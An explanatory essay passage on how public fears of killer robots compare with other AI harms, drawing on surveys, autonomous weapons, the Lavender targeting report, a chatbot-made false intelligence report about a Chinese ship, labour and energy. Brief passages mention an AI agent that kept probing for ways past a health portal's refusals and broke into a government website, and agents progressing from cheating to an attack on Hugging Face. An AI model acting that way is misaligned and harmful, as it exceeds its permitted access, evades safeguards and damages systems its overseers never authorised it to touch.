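The best-known evidence that people fear machines with bodies is in Ipsos MORI's *Public views of Machine Learning* (2017), which the Royal Society commissioned. Members of the public spent weekends in Birmingham and London, or an evening in Oxford or Huddersfield, discussing uses of machine learning. They charted each use by its risk and value to society, and rated self-driving cars the riskiest and medical diagnosis valuable and fairly safe. In general, participants saw more risk in machines that could physically hurt someone than in "virtual" uses such as tailored marketing.

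Nextgov's *People Are Scared of Artificial Intelligence For All the Wrong Reasons* presented this as a survey result. Ipsos MORI did survey 978 people, but the finding about bodies came from the discussions, which don't measure how common a view is. The choice of examples also affected participants' views. Julia Powles, a researcher then at Cornell, told Nextgov that participants were confident serious misdiagnosis wouldn't happen because they had read about a successful Stanford system for assessing breast cancer. A description of Epic's sepsis alarm might have made them less confident.

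Participants saw dangers in data processing once someone had described the systems to them. They worried that predictive policing would lead to stereotyping and that software would pigeonhole them. One person in Oxford feared that a machine's diagnosis of depression could affect someone's career and driving licence.

Two years later, in *Scary Robots*, Cave, Coughlan and Dihal reported on an online survey of 1,078 people in Britain, 622 of whom answered when asked to describe AI to a friend. About 42 percent of the answers referred to computers doing things like learning or making decisions, and 25 percent mentioned robots. According to the paper's abstract, a quarter of respondents thought AI meant robots. That claim is a little stronger than the count supports, since a person can mention robots without thinking that all AI is robotic.

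The survey then presented four hopes and four fears about AI. The table gives the results for four of these eight statements. Respondents answered on ten-point scales, and the percentages include only those who chose one of the three points at the relevant end.

| Statement about AI | Concerned | Thought it likely |
|---|---|---|
| People might rely on it too much, and it might replace them in jobs and relationships | 51% | 35% |
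| People might prefer its company to that of other people | 51% | 18% |
| Computers might become more powerful than people | 45% | 30% |
| It might strengthen the military with smarter weapons | 34% | 42% |

Cave and colleagues suggest that picturing AI with a body might make people worry about "gun-toting killer robots" rather than algorithmic bias. That is plausible, but their survey couldn't test it, because none of its eight statements mentioned bias or privacy. The statement about computers becoming more powerful than people didn't mention robots, so people could fear this without picturing one.

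More recent surveys suggest that people still fear physical machines but also worry about many other uses and effects of AI. In 2023 the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published a survey of more than 4,000 people in Britain. About seven in ten were concerned about driverless cars and about as many about autonomous weapons, making both among the most worrying uses listed. In an American survey that the Pew Research Center published in April 2025, 66 percent of adults were very or extremely concerned about AI giving people inaccurate information, 56 percent about job losses and 55 percent about biased decisions. These figures make it hard to claim that Terminator films have left the public unable to see other dangers, though they don't show what people would have thought of unprompted, because respondents were given a list.

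### Robots and weapons today

Worries about robots have also become less fanciful, because the methods behind chatbots can now control robots. In 2023 Google DeepMind introduced RT-2, a model trained on text and images from the web and on recordings of robots at work. It takes a camera image and an instruction in ordinary English and produces commands for a robot arm as strings of text, much as a chatbot produces a reply.

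The same kind of model can therefore write an email, break into a server or move an arm, and a fault in its training can show up in any of these tasks. The agent that kept looking for a way past the Australian health portal's refusals could only send requests to a computer. A robot that kept looking for a way into a locked cupboard would need different safeguards.

Armed forces already use weapons with some autonomy. In 2021 a United Nations panel reported that Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones, designed to attack without a data link to an operator, had been used in Libya the year before. The panel did not establish that any of them had killed anyone without human direction. In Ukraine, pilots steer some drones most of the way to a vehicle, and image recognition keeps the drones on course if jamming cuts the radio link.

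Software that selects targets can matter more than the machines that strike them. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972, citing intelligence officers, reported that a system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. According to the officers, a check had found that about 10 percent of its choices were wrong, and staff often spent about 20 seconds on a name before approving a strike. If that error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. The Israeli military denied that it used AI to identify militants and described the system as a database for cross-checking intelligence.

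If the officers' account is right, Lavender did much the same job as a fraud score in a welfare office, except that a false positive could be fatal. People watching for killer robots could easily miss it, because a robot would have been involved only at the last step, if at all.

### What people miss when they picture a hostile machine

The usual story about a dangerous robot that people can't turn off leaves out the institutions that could turn their software off but often don't want to. From 1999, Britain's Post Office used accounting software called Horizon, which wrongly showed money missing from local branches. The Post Office insisted that Horizon was reliable, and the courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless someone gave them reason to doubt it. The courts convicted more than 900 people who ran branches, many of them for theft or false accounting. Horizon was ordinary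 software that didn't learn or have goals, and the Post Office could have stopped relying on it at any time.

Dull errors are also easy to overlook. Robodebt's central mistake was to divide a year's income by 26. Tests for dangerous abilities or signs of deception in a model would not have caught this, though an accountant could easily have explained the problem.

People who imagine humanity facing a machine can also forget that harm is usually uneven. All eight statements in the *Scary Robots* survey use "we", "us" or "our", as if AI would affect everyone in the same way. But when the care-management software that Obermeyer's team studied gave a place to a healthier patient, a sicker patient went without one. Extinction would affect everyone, but lesser losses of control would harm some people more than others. If an AI agent cut a city's power for a week, people on home dialysis would be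 in danger long before healthy people with savings and a car.

These criticisms apply more to films than to careful writing about loss of control. In Cotra's scenario, a company's staff gradually hand over their work and access to AI agents, so the institution is central to what goes wrong. But even that scenario describes the agents in much more detail than the managers, whose bonuses might have depended on the next release.

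### What people miss when they picture a biased score

Someone who has long studied risk scores will naturally ask whether the output is accurate and fair. With an AI agent, the output may be fine, but the agent may have done harm to get it. OpenAI asked its agent for figures on public spending on medicine. An auditor who checked only those figures for errors or bias could have approved the agent without learning that it had broken into a government website while gathering them.

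Language that suits a scoring system can hide this difference. An essay in The Conversation (2026) advises writers to avoid making AI the subject of a sentence when it is a tool, to use verbs such as "calculate" and "predict", and to try replacing "AI" with "complex information processing". This is good advice for an article about nH Predict, because it makes readers ask who used the calculation and why, but it is less helpful for an article about the portal. OpenAI was responsible for the agent, but nobody at the company chose to attack that website, and readers need to know that the agent selected the steps itself.

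A focus on scores also gives little warning of dangers that grow with capability. Better accuracy usually means fewer people are wrongly flagged, though in some cases, such as surveillance of protesters, the accurate result is the harmful one. A model that is better at hacking can do more damage even if it makes fewer mistakes. Even a thorough audit for racial bias would not have revealed that OpenAI's agents were moving from simple cheating towards the attack on Hugging Face.

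In September 2026 the journalist Kelsey Piper observed that critics' examples of "real" harm had moved from algorithmic bias to swarms of agents and killer robots. She is partly right. A critic who once dismissed dangerous autonomous machines as fantasy, and now lists them among the harms that deserve attention instead of extinction, should acknowledge that the other side foresaw some of the danger.

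But the remark doesn't fit all the critics. Lennard was writing that month about opposition to data centers and to AI in classrooms, and the L.A. Times column pointed to lost jobs. People who feared superintelligence were also never the only ones worried about killer robots. Human Rights Watch called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons in 2012, two years before Bostrom's book came out. And people should change their examples when the world changes. Piper's observation is a good reason to distrust anyone who calls a danger speculative just because it hasn't happened yet, but we can't use it to predict which of the remaining speculative dangers will come true.

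### The false report about a Chinese ship

During the US war with Iran in spring 2026, American forces received an intelligence report that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. In September, Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed in the CNN article *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* that the report was false and that an analyst had prepared it with AI.

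Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* relays CNN's account. An analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to format the findings as a standard intelligence report, and circulated it. Armed personnel were preparing to board the ship, and aircraft were already in the air, when officials examined the report more closely. They found out how the analyst had produced it and stopped the operation.

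*Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (The Straits Times, 2026) notes that CNN relied on four anonymous sources. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. One source said the intelligence report "almost started a war", but that claim is hard to judge. People have made this sort of mistake without a chatbot. In 1993 the United States wrongly accused another Chinese ship, the *Yinhe*, of taking ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. Inspectors in Saudi Arabia found none on board. China was furious, but there was no war.

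The second use of AI may have done as much damage as the first. Commanders are used to trusting reports in the standard format, so the formatting made a chatbot's guess look like checked work. Similarly, an investigator told detectives that somebody had "recognized" Kimberlee Williams, without mentioning the software. In both cases, the people who had to act could not tell where the claim came from.

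This case doesn't fit the robot picture, because the chatbot had no body, pursued no goal of its own and only answered questions. It doesn't fit the data picture very well either, because the analyst was asking about cargo, and the chatbot didn't score a person or learn from past cases to predict a badly chosen target. Neither a kill switch nor a test of whether the chatbot treated different groups fairly would have prevented the error. A rule that every claim in an intelligence report must link to its source document might have, because a second analyst could then have compared the chatbot's conclusion with the manifest.

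According to Ynetnews, CNN contrasted the incident with AI "going out of control" and called it the more immediate danger. The contrast is fair about the cause, but the consequences could have been large and widespread. An armed clash between the United States and China is close to the standard example of an event that makes a larger catastrophe more likely. A person could therefore worry about this incident because it had already happened, because of what it might have led to, or both.

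The conditions behind the AI error that nearly led the US military to board a Chinese ship remain. Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China* reports that different parts of the US government use different tools under different safety standards, with no common standard for verifying their output. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* reports that, according to CNN's sources, comparable errors had happened before. A source quoted in Newsit's *Λάθος πληροφορία από ΑΙ λίγο έλειψε να ξεκινήσει πόλεμο* said AI is increasingly used to choose targets, without real guidance on how a human in the process will prevent civilian deaths or friendly fire.

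The Maritime Executive points out that the newest models invent results less often. That helps, but the Pentagon plans to give AI tools to about three million staff. If a tenth of them asked one question a day, and only one answer in 1,000 contained a serious error, they would receive 300 such errors every day. People may also check less carefully as errors become rarer. The officials who stopped the boarding had a reason to check carefully, since the target was a Chinese ship. They might have given a report about a fishing boat less scrutiny.

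### Workers, electricity, power and delay

The images of a rebellious machine and a biased score both leave out the people and power stations behind AI. The Conversation quotes the scholar Kate Crawford, who describes AI as "made from natural resources, fuel, human labor," among other things. Many critics of present harms, including Bender and Hanna, write about these people and resources, but arguments about bias versus extinction tend to omit them.

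In January 2023 Time reported that workers in Kenya had labelled descriptions of sexual abuse and violence so that OpenAI could train its software to recognise such material. Their employer, the contractor Sama, paid them about $1.32 to $2 an hour. The filter protected users, and in that sense the labelling was safety work. An auditor could find the finished chatbot unbiased and obedient without learning anything about the people who had read those descriptions all day.

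The International Energy Agency estimated that data centers used about 1.5 percent of the world's electricity in 2024 and expected their consumption to roughly double by 2030. AI accounts for only part of this use. The share varies widely by place, and in Ireland it was 21 percent of metered electricity in 2023. Households near a cluster of data centers may also face higher bills to pay for new power lines.

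Concentrated power is a more serious omission, because fixing the problems that either picture describes could make power more concentrated. Suppose engineers build an AI system that treats every group equally and always does what its owner intends. People worried about bias or loss of control would have less to object to, but the owner could run a police force or a propaganda office with very few employees. Rulers have always needed many people to carry out their orders, and some of those people have refused, leaked documents or worked slowly on purpose, which a fully obedient system would not do.

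The public seems to see this danger more readily than either picture would suggest. In the *Scary Robots* survey, 62 percent of respondents disagreed that they could influence how AI develops, and several blamed companies or governments that never ask for their views. The Royal Society review compared AI with genetically modified crops, where much of the public argument was about whether a few corporations would control the food supply. It presented this argument partly as a distraction from the crops' actual risks and benefits. With AI, control by a few companies is itself one of the risks. In the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, for example, the limits on surveillance depended on which supplier the government chose.

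People who concentrate on harm of any kind can also forget the harm of not using a useful system. The Royal Society review warned that false fears could lead to "lost opportunities", and the Swedish breast screening trial, in which radiologists found more cancers with AI's help, suggests one example. A health service that waited ten years for perfect evidence would miss cancers it could have found, and nobody would hold an inquiry into those cases, because no machine would have made a mistake. The trial doesn't show how many deaths the delay would cause.

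Driverless cars, which participants in Ipsos MORI's 2016 discussions thought the riskiest use, may now be another example. Researchers at Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, reported in 2025 that over 56.7 million miles its cars had far fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers would have had on similar roads. Waymo has an interest in that result, and the figures come from places where it chose to operate. If they hold up elsewhere, a city that bans the cars for safety will have more people injured than if it allowed them.
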